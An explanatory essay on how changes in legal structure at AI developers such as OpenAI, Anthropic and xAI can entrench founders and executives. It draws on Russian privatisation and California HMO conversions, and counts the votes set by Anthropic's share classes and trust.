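# How changes in AI company governance can entrench insiders, and how to guard against it

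## Who controls an AI company, and why a change of structure puts that control at risk

Corporate governance is the set of rules that determine who runs a company, who chooses those people and who can remove them. At most companies it mainly concerns shareholders, employees and creditors. It has drawn wider attention at the developers of the most capable AI systems because some of them have promised to serve a public purpose as well as make a profit, and such a promise means little unless someone can enforce it. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gives a group of outside trustees the power to choose most of its directors. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Between 2019 and 2026 each of the three went through a *transition*, meaning a change in legal form, ownership or oversight, and each transition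 again raised the question of who could overrule the people in charge.

The problem can arise even in a block of flats that sixty households own together. A manager and two staff run the building, and a committee of five residents approves the budget and can dismiss the manager. The manager proposes turning the cooperative into a company, which could borrow for a new roof. The committee has to approve the change, and two members hesitate. The manager offers each of the five members a permanent seat on the new company's board and a free parking space, and drafts rules that let the board fill its own vacancies. The committee votes yes, and the block gets its roof. Some years later the residents want a different manager, but they have no vote that can bring one in.

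The manager and staff in this story are *insiders*. In a company, insiders are the founders, executives and employees, as distinct from outside investors, independent overseers and the public. An *overseer*, such as the committee, is a person or body that has the task of checking management and is meant to be independent of it. The offer of seats and parking was *co-optation*, which means winning over possible opponents by giving them a stake or a seat, so that they come to share the interests of those they could have checked. *Capture* happens when an overseer comes to serve the people it should be checking. Co-optation can cause capture, but so can friendship with management or dependence on it for information, even if nobody offers anything. *Entrenchment* means that those meant to check the insiders can no longer remove or overrule them, as the residents discovered at the end. The manager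 is entrenched even though nobody in the story broke a rule and the manager may well be good at the job. Entrenchment becomes visible only when somebody tries to use a power they no longer have.

### The legal parts

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the law or the company's charter provides otherwise. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires the rest of the staff. Stockholders elect the directors, may remove them and may sue them. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's account of its own structure, points out that only stockholders have these rights, and concludes that all the main ways company law holds directors accountable push them to put stockholders' financial interests first. According to *The Delaware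 Way*, the state's guide to its company law, some major transactions need the consent of both the board and the stockholders.

Directors owe *fiduciary duties*, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. In Delaware, the duty of loyalty bars directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Courts defer to the business decisions of directors who meet both duties. A change of structure puts the duty of loyalty at risk, because directors may gain personally from the plan they vote on.

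A shareholder's portion of the votes can differ from their portion of the ownership, because a company's charter may create *share classes* with extra votes, no votes, or the right to elect particular directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the outside counsel who designed the arrangement, explains that the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors do so through shares with a very small financial claim. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A stock exchange treats a listed company as a *controlled company* when one holder elects most of its directors, and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has that status on Nasdaq, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) noted on the first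 day of trading.

A nonprofit has no stockholders. Its directors must serve a stated purpose, and they commonly choose their own successors. When a nonprofit owns or controls a business, as at OpenAI, it is called a *nonprofit parent*, and its directors take the place of stockholders. The state provides the outside check. In *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, Frazier (2025) writes that OpenAI has in effect made a contract with California and Delaware to keep to its mission in return for benefits such as tax exemption, and that the two states' attorneys general decide whether it has done so. He doubts that states have the capacity for the task.

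A *public benefit corporation* is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a public purpose written into the charter and with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI's business and Anthropic both take this form. Few people can enforce the balancing duty. Under *Delaware § 365*, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so a member of the public who thinks the company has betrayed its purpose has no claim as a beneficiary of that purpose.

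A recent ruling gave directors of public benefit corporations more discretion when they sell control. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available to stockholders, a rule known as *Revlon*. On 29 July 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that the rule does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because the statute requires its directors to weigh other interests too. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (Cooley, 2026) presents this as the first decision on the question. A board can now turn down a higher bid for the sake of the mission. But stockholders have also lost a test they might have used to challenge a board that chose a buyer because it suited management.

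The last piece is the *purpose trust*, which exists to advance a purpose. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for the benefit of particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust has no such people, so its founding documents or the law must give someone else the right to enforce it. For Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Morley and colleagues list the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but again not the public.

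### The transitions, 2019 to 2026

- March 2019: OpenAI's nonprofit sets up OpenAI LP, a company that can take investment. OpenAI (2019) capped the returns of first-round investors at 100 times their money, assigned anything above the caps to the nonprofit, and left the nonprofit's board in control.
- 2023: Anthropic creates the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees start with the right to elect one of five directors, on a schedule that leads to a majority. By the time of the listing they elect four of seven.
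- October 2025: The nonprofit becomes the OpenAI Foundation and the business becomes OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- February 2026: SpaceX buys xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, reported the purchase as a step ahead of a share listing.
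- June 2026: SpaceX begins trading on Nasdaq on 12 June after raising $75 billion, as Mealha (2026) reported, with Musk in control through a special class of shares.
- November 2026: Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Anthropic (2026) put the gross proceeds of the offering at about $93.5 billion, with a further $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies.

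xAI's case stands apart. Musk owned both the buyer and the company it bought, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported, so insider control came before the transition and the listing carried it into a public company. At OpenAI and Anthropic there were overseers with a mandate of their own, and the harder question is what became of them.

### Why a transition is the exposed moment

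Insiders who want more power normally have to take it from someone who can refuse. During a change of structure, they can make the shift in power part of a large proposal, much of which has good reasons behind it. OpenAI, for example, needed more capital than donations could supply, and Anthropic had committed, by The Tech Portal's count, to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. An overseer who objects to one clause about votes can then seem to be obstructing the whole plan.

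A restructuring plan often needs approval from the bodies it will replace or rearrange. OpenAI's board unanimously approved the 2025 terms, with advice from independent financial advisers. Under those terms, every sitting Foundation director except one would also serve on the new company's board. OpenAI said the overlap was meant to avoid fragmented governance, and a unanimous vote is no evidence of a bad motive, but the directors were still voting on their own future seats. OpenAI had recognized the risk of conflicts of interest by 2019, when its paperwork allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake and let only directors without one vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Such a rule protects the mission only while it is in force, and a restructuring can change it.

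OpenAI's history offers some evidence that outside approval matters. In late 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, explored ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Researchers, academics and other critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and attributed the decision to its talks with the two offices and the views of civic leaders. Frazier records that Page Hedley, a former employee and one of the critics, objected that the revised plan would still drop OpenAI's enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit. The attorneys general's consent was harder to obtain than the board's, probably mainly because they had no seats or shares at stake, though we cannot tell from the record how either office would have acted without the public letters.

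Anyone who can block a change of structure can also ask for something in return for allowing it. Under the charter and the statute, those who can formally block it include directors, stockholders with a vote on the matter and, for a charity, the state. Other people can stop a plan without a vote. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and that four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Staff who can leave together and investors who can withhold the next round of funding have something close to a veto, and anyone planning a transition has to take them into account.

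When people bargain over a change of structure, the kind of concession they receive matters more than whether they receive one. A payment leaves control of the company as it was, while a board seat or a class of votes gives its holder power that lasts after the bargain is done. Anthropic's 2023 changes are a mild and openly declared example. When the company created the trust's shares, it also created a board seat for investors to fill, so that their views would be directly represented, and it allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Those concessions went to outside investors, but similar concessions to founders or executives would give votes to the people the board is supposed to supervise.

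The last danger is that provisional terms become hard to change. Transitions run to deadlines. Anthropic filed its amended prospectus on 2 November 2026, set a price range on 10 November and was trading nine days later. Investors could accept the voting arrangements or not buy the shares, but they could not negotiate the terms. Not every transition is rushed, however. OpenAI spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general, and Anthropic spent a year choosing its first trustees. A more dependable reason for concern is that once insiders hold enough votes to block an amendment, any correction needs their agreement, however carefully the original terms were written.

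Designers face a trade-off between keeping a structure easy to fix and protecting it from change. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might update its structure as the world changed, and by 2025 it had removed its caps on returns. Anthropic called its trust an experiment and made it easier to amend at first. It raised the stockholder majority required to amend the trust as the trust's power grew, because it expected experience to accumulate and the stakes to rise. This method suits a structure that works, but if the trustees turned out to be badly chosen or captured, the rising threshold would make the problem harder to fix.

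### What the dispute is about

People who defend insider control of an AI company usually start with the pressure that investors put on it. Anthropic's version of the argument rests on *externalities*, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A customer who dislikes the terms can bargain or leave, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for the risks it creates. Since ordinary company law makes directors answer to stockholders, a company that means to hold back a dangerous but profitable product needs someone in control whom stockholders cannot replace. That could be the founders who wrote the mission, or independent trustees. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times,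 *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A chief executive whom impatient stockholders could dismiss would find that promise harder to keep.

Critics of insider control accept most of this but ask who could act if the insiders changed their minds. Votes that stop a hedge fund from forcing an early release also stop a pension fund from removing founders who have abandoned the mission. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the choice of Anthropic's five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed, because the law requires it to publish so little.

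The worry has also shifted from investors to founders. Before the listing, the essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from Anthropic's published information that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that nobody had shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since November 2026, outside investors have been unable to outvote the founders on general shareholder matters. This eases the worry about investors but leaves open who could restrain the founders.

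Both accounts predict the same conduct while the insiders' interests and the mission agree, so years of good behaviour cannot show which account is right. Their predictions differ when the two conflict, as they might over a model that would earn billions but that some of the company's overseers think unsafe to release. Under Delaware's default rule, the board would make that decision. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in Anthropic's arrangements for leaving such a decision to the directors.

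## How concessions to managers and staff became control in earlier transitions

AI companies' new structures are too recent to settle the dispute over insider control, but older transitions have a longer record. From 1992 the Russian government turned thousands of state enterprises into share companies, and in the 1980s and 1990s several nonprofit health plans in California became for-profit businesses. Before these changes, someone else could dismiss the managers, at least on paper. Afterward, many managers held most of the votes or had the backing of those who did, largely because of terms that the responsible officials had approved.

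### Russian enterprises, 1992 to 1994

Russia's reformers wanted to take control of industry away from politicians, who used state firms to keep voters employed and paid for it with subsidies. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) explain in *Privatizing Russia* that although the state owned the firms, managers and employees effectively controlled them by then, and their lobbies controlled parliament. The three economists helped develop the ideas behind the privatization programme, so they have first-hand knowledge of it and a stake in its reputation. Not everyone accepted that the state had the right to hand out the shares. Supyan describes left-wing groups and trade unionists who wanted to give the firms to their workforces outright, or sell to them on instalments with cheap government loans.

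Anatoly Chubais, who headed the state property committee, therefore had to make concessions to insiders. Each enterprise first re-registered as a company whose shares all belonged to the state. Its workers then voted for one of three packages of cheap shares for themselves and their managers. Next, the company filed a plan to sell the rest, mainly at auctions where citizens paid with vouchers. The state had offered every Russian a voucher for 25 roubles, about five US cents, and the average company sold a little over a fifth of its shares for vouchers.

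| Option | What insiders could get | Registered firms choosing it by July 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers: 25% free, without votes. Top managers: 5% at a nominal price. Both: a further 10% at a discount | 21.0% |
| 2 | Managers and workers together: 51%, all with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992, and a further 5% cheaply | 77.8% |
| 3 | Managers: up to 40% at very low prices, if they promised to keep the firm out of bankruptcy | 1.3% |

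Under the second option, insiders could buy a majority at a price that inflation had made very low. They could pay over time, in cash or vouchers, or out of the enterprise's retained earnings, so a firm could in effect fund its own purchase by its staff. Boycko and colleagues report that most workforces said they chose this option because control might otherwise go to outsiders. Firms took the first option when workers could not afford the shares under the second, or when managers got on so badly with workers that they did not want workers to have votes.

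Two small surveys, of 55 firms in total, asked managers who owned the shares afterwards. Insiders held an average of 70% in one survey and 61% in the other, while outside investors held 14% and 19%. These figures are self-reported, but later numbers are similar. In The Moscow Times' *Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), a former adviser to the programme put managers' share of the big state companies at a fifth and employees' share at about 40%.

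Managers' own shares did not guarantee that they would win a vote, so their workers' shares mattered a great deal. In the one survey that separated the two groups, the management team owned about 17%. Managers gathered their workers' votes, sometimes informally and sometimes through formal trust arrangements, and many encouraged staff to buy more shares for this purpose. When a Russian graduate of Harvard Business School bought 6% of the Vladimir Tractor Works, his former employer, and stood for chief executive, he lost to the incumbent. According to Boycko and colleagues, managers survived several takeover attempts only because the workers supported them.

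Boycko and colleagues think managers gained more from the lack of a large outside shareholder in each firm than from the cheap shares. Czech firms got such investors as part of privatisation, and Polish firms were expecting investment funds with large blocks of shares. Russian managers would have fought a large outside owner, so the reformers did not impose one. Some investors still built up large holdings by collecting vouchers. To resist them, managers threatened workers with dismissal and challengers with violence, rigged votes, refused to record share purchases in the company's register, and illegally rewrote charters so that each shareholder had one vote however many shares they owned. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski, in *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, later surveyed 148 of the investment funds that had collected vouchers. The funds held shares in about 5,000 firms and had relatively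 little influence on how insiders ran them.

Share prices roughly show what outsiders expected from such firms. All of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion at the auction prices of early 1993. That was about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 at American manufacturers. Boycko and colleagues attributed some of the gap to worn-out equipment and most of it to an expectation that workers, managers and the government would take nearly all the returns, leaving little for outside shareholders. Robert Shiller, who discussed their paper, found it hard to believe that investors gave the average firm almost no chance of paying them anything. Prices jumped when President Yeltsin defeated parliament that autumn, which suggests that political risk explains much of why they had been so low.

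Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) had supported privatisation, hoping that private owners' pursuit of profit would revive the Russian economy. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, they write that it did not. Their first explanation is *self-dealing*, in which the people who control a company enrich themselves at its expense. They argue that rapid mass privatisation tends to lead to massive self-dealing unless a country already has good institutions for controlling it, which a country leaving central planning is most unlikely to have.

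The designers reply that no better programme could have passed. When they drew it up, parliamentary groups demanding total worker ownership looked like the greatest threat to privatisation. By offering workers a large stake, the reformers gained them as allies against the managers' lobby. They won over many managers as well. Jeffrey Sachs, another early adviser, commented that state managers and workers who had opposed reform became supporters once they owned part of their enterprises, and that heavy insider ownership was worth accepting for the sake of speed. The central bureaucracy, which got nothing, kept fighting the programme at every step. *Voucher Privatization* (1994), by the same three economists, maintains that politics largely determines the design of such schemes and that the economic results can still be satisfactory.

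This account of co-optation is candid, and the need for some concession seems well established, but it is less clear that it had to be this one. Stanley Fischer, commenting on the 1993 paper, complained that its writers attributed a decision to politics whenever they were uncomfortable with it, and observed that there was presumably more than one way to satisfy the politicians. The programme itself contained an alternative. Its first option gave workers a quarter of the firm in free, non-voting shares, and a fifth of firms took it. Parliament might have rejected a law that offered nothing more, so the designers may still be right. But their argument shows only why insiders had to gain from the change, not why they had to gain a permanent majority.

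### Health plans in California

Russia had almost no company law in 1992, but managers also gained voting control in California, which had regulators, rival bidders and newspapers.

Several health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which collect a fixed premium and arrange their members' care in return, developed as tax-exempt nonprofits. California law required an HMO that became a for-profit company to give its "fair market value" to a charitable foundation, and the state's Department of Corporations had to approve the conversion. The size of the gift therefore depended on who estimated the value. The Los Angeles Times' *Critics Oppose Health Net's For-Profit Plan* reports that Inland Health Plan in San Bernardino converted in 1985 at a fair market value of $562,000. A year later, a joint venture led by the insurer Aetna bought it for $37.5 million, almost 67 times as much. Similarly, the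 Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the managers of a nonprofit hospital bought it for $6.3 million in 1983 and resold it two years later for $29.6 million, and that the Internal Revenue Service ruled they had paid less than it was worth.

Health Net, the state's second-largest HMO, is the best-documented case. Its managers had a respectable reason to convert, because as a nonprofit it could not raise money from investors to rebuild its reserves. In spring 1991 they proposed that the new foundation receive $108 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), only $15 million would be paid at once and the rest over 15 years, nearly all of it from cash generated by Health Net's own operations. In a separate transaction, 32 managers, led by the president, Roger Greaves, would buy the company for $1.5 million.

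Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, protested that the contribution was tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars too low. Then the hospital company Humana bid $225 million, the investor group Shamrock $200 million and the insurer Pacific Mutual $135 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net Receives Another Buyout Offer*. The managers resisted all these bids and by October had raised their own figure to $127 million. The state regulator eventually settled on $300 million, with $75 million in cash and the rest over 15 years (Los Angeles Times, 1993). The foundation also received 80% of the shares in Health Net's new holding company.

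Critics and outside bidders nearly tripled the charity's money. The foundation got more than the highest outside bid, plus most of the company's future growth, but its shares carried no votes. The managers bought the remaining 20% of the shares, which carried all the votes, for the same $1.5 million they had offered at the start. That price values the whole holding company at $7.5 million. The figure is low partly because the company had taken on such a large debt to the foundation, but it suggests the managers paid little, if anything, for control. Health Net had also organised the foundation that was to hold the public's stake.

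Health Net gave shares to other employees, which cut the foundation's holding to 73%. It also merged with Qual-Med, a Colorado competitor that had gone to court over the state's approval of the conversion. In January 1994, after the merger, Greaves and four other managers paid themselves $3.3 million in bonuses. The regulator tried to stop the payments and lost in court, a company spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1994). The foundation owned most of the shares but had no vote it could use to object. It did grow rich from the transaction, which was worth about $350 million at first and more than $1 billion after later mergers, according to an article from Grantmakers In Health, an association of health charities.

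Managers could fairly say that they had helped to create that wealth. The two sides argued openly over this claim when Blue Cross of California became the for-profit company WellPoint. Governing, a magazine on state and local government, quotes one opponent who found it "preposterous" that the other side should be entitled to the money, and WellPoint's general counsel, Tom Gaiser, who said the charities had benefited from "our good performance". Both had a point. Good management had added value, but inside an organisation that paid no tax because it promised to serve the public. The public fared much worse in Nevada, where regulators, including an insurance commissioner who had worked for Blue Cross, neglected to value the state's Blue Cross plan before Colorado's bought it in 1996. The state got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

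The Health Net affair led to demands for new rules, also mostly about money. Consumers Union petitioned the Department of Corporations to block the deal and change its rules to stop the "looting" of nonprofit HMOs by "self-dealing" executives. In Congress, Representative Pete Stark proposed a tax to prevent such cases. A higher price or a tax would have made a management buyout less profitable, but a rule on price alone does not settle who should hold the votes.

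### Why staff side with managers

Some Russian workers backed their managers because they feared for their jobs. *Managers, Workers, and Corporate Control* (Pagano and Volpin, 2005) presents a model in which staff support their managers willingly and no secret bargain is needed.

In the model, a founder sells most of a company to scattered shareholders and appoints a manager who owns a small stake. An outside investor, the *raider*, can take over by buying a controlling block of shares. Whoever is in charge decides how closely to check that employees are working. Checking is unpleasant, so a manager who does little of it enjoys what Pagano and Volpin call a quiet life.

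A firm pays its workers a wage w, and they could earn w₀ elsewhere. For them, making an effort is equivalent to losing c in wages, and the manager has a probability q of catching a worker who makes none. A worker who is caught falls back to w₀, so workers make the effort only if their expected loss from being caught, q(w − w₀), is at least c. The lowest wage that achieves this is w₀ + c/q, so a manager who checks less has to pay more.

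Suppose workers could earn 100 elsewhere and would give up 10 in pay to avoid working hard. A manager who catches a quarter of idlers must pay 140 to keep workers from idling, but one who catches half need pay only 120. Closer checking therefore saves 20 per worker, of which a manager who owns 5% of the company gains 1 and a raider who owns half gains 10. If avoiding the trouble of close checking is worth 3 per worker to either of them, the manager will check less and pay 140, while the raider would check closely and pay 120. Other shareholders bear nearly all the cost of the higher wage, and each worker stands to lose 20 if the raider takes over.

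The generous terms protect the manager in two ways. Long-term contracts that a new owner cannot renegotiate reduce what a raider could save by buying the company, which makes it a less attractive target. Pagano and Volpin call workers under such contracts a "shark repellent". Staff whose terms a new owner could cut have a reason to resist the takeover, by lobbying against it or, if they own shares, by refusing to sell. They then act as "white squires", friendly investors who help to fend off a hostile bid. Workers can rely on the manager's promises because high pay and light supervision suit him even after the threat has passed. Pagano and Volpin predict that managers with small stakes and a strong attachment to their posts will set up employee share plans as a defence, and add that long contracts with suppliers and lasting commitments to charities can build similar groups of supporters.

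The evidence on share plans fits the model reasonably well. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) compares firms' plans by size. At firms with a moderate number of employees, plans with less than 5% of the shares raised the company's value and benefited both staff and shareholders. The effect was weaker in very large workforces, where each person's effort hardly changes the value of their own shares. Some plans above 5% also raised productivity and pay, but on average they achieved little, because firms often set them up for purposes other than motivating staff, which could include defending against a takeover. The comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive, because companies choose the size of their plans and those that choose large ones may differ in other ways.

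In *Employee-Manager Alliances and Shareholder Returns from Acquisitions*, Masulis, Wang and Xie find that where employees hold substantial voting rights, managers are harder to remove through a takeover and make acquisitions that reduce the company's value. Employees with many shares also lose money when a chief executive overpays for another company, which could give them a reason to restrain the chief executive, but their support for managers outweighs it. That support depends on managers treating them well.

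### Warning signs in a proposed transition

Chubais's reformers and Health Net's managers both had real reasons for their proposals. The signs below can also appear in a well-intentioned plan, but they are still reasons to ask for a change in the terms, or at least a better explanation.

- Insiders receive votes or seats in return for their consent when money or non-voting shares might have been enough.
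- After the change no outsider will hold enough votes to challenge management. The outside owners may be too scattered, as in Russia, or they may own most of the company and have no vote, like Health Net's foundation.
- The managers who want to buy also propose the price, resist rival offers, or pay out of the organisation's own funds.
- Staff votes reach the count through an arrangement that managers run, or staff have good reason to expect worse treatment from anyone who replaces those managers.
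- Management sets up the body that will hold the public's stake, or the officials who review the deal used to work for the organisation.
- Supporters defend a permanent arrangement with a temporary emergency. If a deal really has to pass this month, its terms can still come up for review in three years.

Public criticism of a transition tends to focus on the price, because people can compare figures. Health Net's critics argued well about the price, but the voting terms barely changed.

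### Where AI companies differ

The greatest difference is that staff at an AI company can leave for a rival within days. In Pagano and Volpin's model, a worker who leaves earns only the going wage, and the firm hires a less productive replacement who still brings in more than he is paid. A company whose value depends heavily on a few hundred researchers may well lose more than they do if they leave. Staff in that position can protect a chief executive without owning any shares, as OpenAI's did with their letter of November 2023. Denying votes to staff would have weakened the alliance in Russia, but it does much less to weaken one at an AI company.

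The freedom to leave can also work against managers. A Russian worker who distrusted the director of the local tractor plant often had nowhere else to go, but a researcher who thinks an AI company has abandoned its safety commitments can resign, say so in public and perhaps take colleagues along. Founders who depend on such people have to keep persuading them, a check that neither Health Net nor most Russian firms had. It is hard to predict whether this freedom will help or hurt managers, since that depends on what staff would give up by leaving and whether they care more about the company's leaders or its mission.

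Kraakman and colleagues trace much of Russia's trouble to missing legal institutions. An American AI company is unlikely to falsify its share register or threaten investors at the annual meeting, so Health Net is the closer precedent. Its managers gained control through a lawful process with the state's approval.

AI insiders also have a better claim to a reward than most of the people in these cases. Soviet-era directors had inherited their factories, whereas the founders and staff of AI companies built the products that made the companies valuable, although OpenAI's did so for years under a charity. But their claim is to money, and giving them the power to choose their own overseers would need a separate justification.

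The public also stands to lose something different in OpenAI's case. The California foundation could spend its billion dollars on health whether or not it had a say in running Health Net, so a good price did much to keep the charity's promise. But if OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its power to stop a dangerous AI system, money alone could not buy that power back, however highly the nonprofit was valued.

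The Russian argument for insider control also applies to AI companies, with investors in the place of politicians. Boycko and colleagues preferred control by managers with large stakes to control by ministers with none, and thought insider ownership might well suit smaller firms. But they still wanted some external check on managers at the largest companies.

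## Mapping who can appoint, remove and overrule whom

People outside management can check it only if they can win a vote that management opposes. Anyone with the company's documents can find out whether they can by counting the votes, even before a transition takes effect, while the terms can still be changed.

1. List the decisions that would matter in a serious dispute. Every list should include dismissing the chief executive, replacing a director, amending the charter, and dissolving the overseer or cutting its powers.
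2. Find the rule for each decision. It may be in the statute, the charter, the bylaws, a trust agreement or a private agreement among stockholders. Note who votes, what fraction has to agree, and whether that means a fraction of all the votes that exist or only of those cast.
3. Find the *deciding group*, which is the fewest people whose agreement is enough to carry the decision. Only human beings count. Where a trust or another company holds the votes, find out how many of its members it takes to direct them.
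4. Find the fewest people who can block the decision.
5. Ask who can replace the people in both groups, and go on asking until the answer is either a real outsider or the insiders themselves.

If each member of a body has one vote and a decision needs k of n members, any k members can carry it and any n − k + 1 can block it. On a board of seven that decides by simple majority, four directors can carry a motion and four can block it. If the rule is 75%, six must agree, because 75% of seven is 5.25, and two can block. A high threshold protects whatever is already in place, whether that is the mission or the management.

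People tend to skip the last step. In the block of flats with the ambitious manager, dismissing him took a majority of a small committee before the conversion and a majority of a small board afterwards. Someone who counted only those votes would have found no change, but the residents had lost control because the board now filled its own vacancies.

### Anthropic's shares and board seats

Anthropic went public in November 2026 with five classes of common stock, which NDTV Profit and Financial Express describe from its prospectus.

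| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary stockholders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Strategic business partners | Generally none | Yes |
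| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes most of the directors, and generally has no other vote | No |

Class N limits the influence of Amazon and Google, although The Tech Portal valued each of their stakes at more than $100 billion at the offer price. The shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when a partner transfers them to an unrelated buyer. OpenAI also has a Class N, but its version carries the OpenAI Foundation's power over the board. Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the prospectus on his blog, thezvi.

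The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, and Classes F and A vote together on the other three. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, those three were to go to Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president and board chair; and a third person Anthropic had not yet named.

### Why the public cannot win a general vote

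Founder LLC casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which include the election of the three directors and most shareholder proposals. Class A holders together cast the other 49.9%, so the founders would win even if every Class A holder voted against Founder LLC.

Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' share of the votes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays CNBC's account of the prospectus, reports that the founders' votes do not depend on their economic stake and that new shares cannot dilute them. The single Class F share must therefore gain votes whenever Class A grows. If the Class A holders have N votes, Founder LLC has 0.501/0.499 × N, or about 1.004N. Founder LLC would have about 10.04 billion votes against 10 billion Class A votes, and about 11.04 billion if the company then sold another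 billion shares.

Founders of other listed companies often hold shares with ten votes each. Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). At ten votes a share, a 10% stake would carry 52.6% of the votes (100 for every 90 cast by everyone else), so Anthropic's founders did not start with unusually many votes for a founder-led company. But holders of ten-vote shares lose their majority once they own less than one-eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, and a company that keeps raising money can easily push its founders below that line, whereas Anthropic's founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

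Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a majority directs the Class F share, so four people can decide any general vote. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, counting some options and stock awards, so any four own a little under 6% of the company. The three outvoted founders could vote their own Class A shares with the public, but those votes are already part of the 49.9%, so they would not change the result.

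The Straits Times contrasts this arrangement with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk alone. Needing four people is better than needing one, since a founder with a reckless plan has to persuade three others. The check would be stronger if the seven were strangers, but two are brother and sister, all of them worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic together, and five years later none has left the group. Their unity may reflect good judgement about one another, but it makes a split less likely on the questions where outsiders might hope for one.

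### Who can carry and block the main decisions

The table below assumes that the directors and the trustees each decide by a simple majority of all their members. This rule is common but not universal, and some decisions of Anthropic's board require more than a simple majority.

| Decision | Who votes | Fewest who can carry it | Fewest who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive | The board | 4 directors | 4 directors |
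| Replace a director whom the trust elected | The trustees | 3 of 5 trustees | 3 of 5 trustees |
| Replace one of the other three directors | Classes F and A | 4 founders | 4 founders |
| Amend the charter on an ordinary matter | The board and the stockholders | 4 directors and 4 founders | 4 directors or 4 founders |
| End the trust or cut its powers | Founders and employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Depends on the charter's threshold | Depends on the charter's threshold |

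The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit points out. It can only elect directors who are willing to dismiss him and remove those who are not. If the three directors in the shareholder seats all support him, the trust's four must all vote to dismiss him, and one hesitant director can keep him in office until the trustees replace that director. The three directors on the founders' side, if they agree, need to persuade only one of the trust's four to win an ordinary board vote. Directors do not always vote in blocs, and all seven owe the same legal duties, but the chief executive and his sister hold two of the three shareholder seats, and the third director's seat depends on the founders' votes.

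The trust's board majority depends on a single seat. Press accounts count four seats as the trust's, but Mowshowitz writes that one of them is "trickier" than the rest. If the trust can freely choose only three directors, its choices could not outvote the other four. Until someone has closely read the charter's rule for that seat, the claim that "the trust elects a majority" describes ordinary circumstances and may not hold in a dispute.

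The trustees' voting rule matters just as much. Neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues said in their 2023 accounts of the trust how many trustees must agree to elect or remove a director. If a simple majority of five is enough, three people choose most of the board of a company worth more than a trillion dollars, so it also matters a great deal how trustees are chosen.

Decisions that need both the board and the stockholders, such as charter amendments under Delaware's default rule, give the trust and the founders a veto over each other, at least on paper. Because Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, six people could pass an ordinary amendment, regardless of how hundreds of thousands of Class A holders voted: the two Amodeis, the director in the third shareholder seat, one of the trust's directors, and two more founders.

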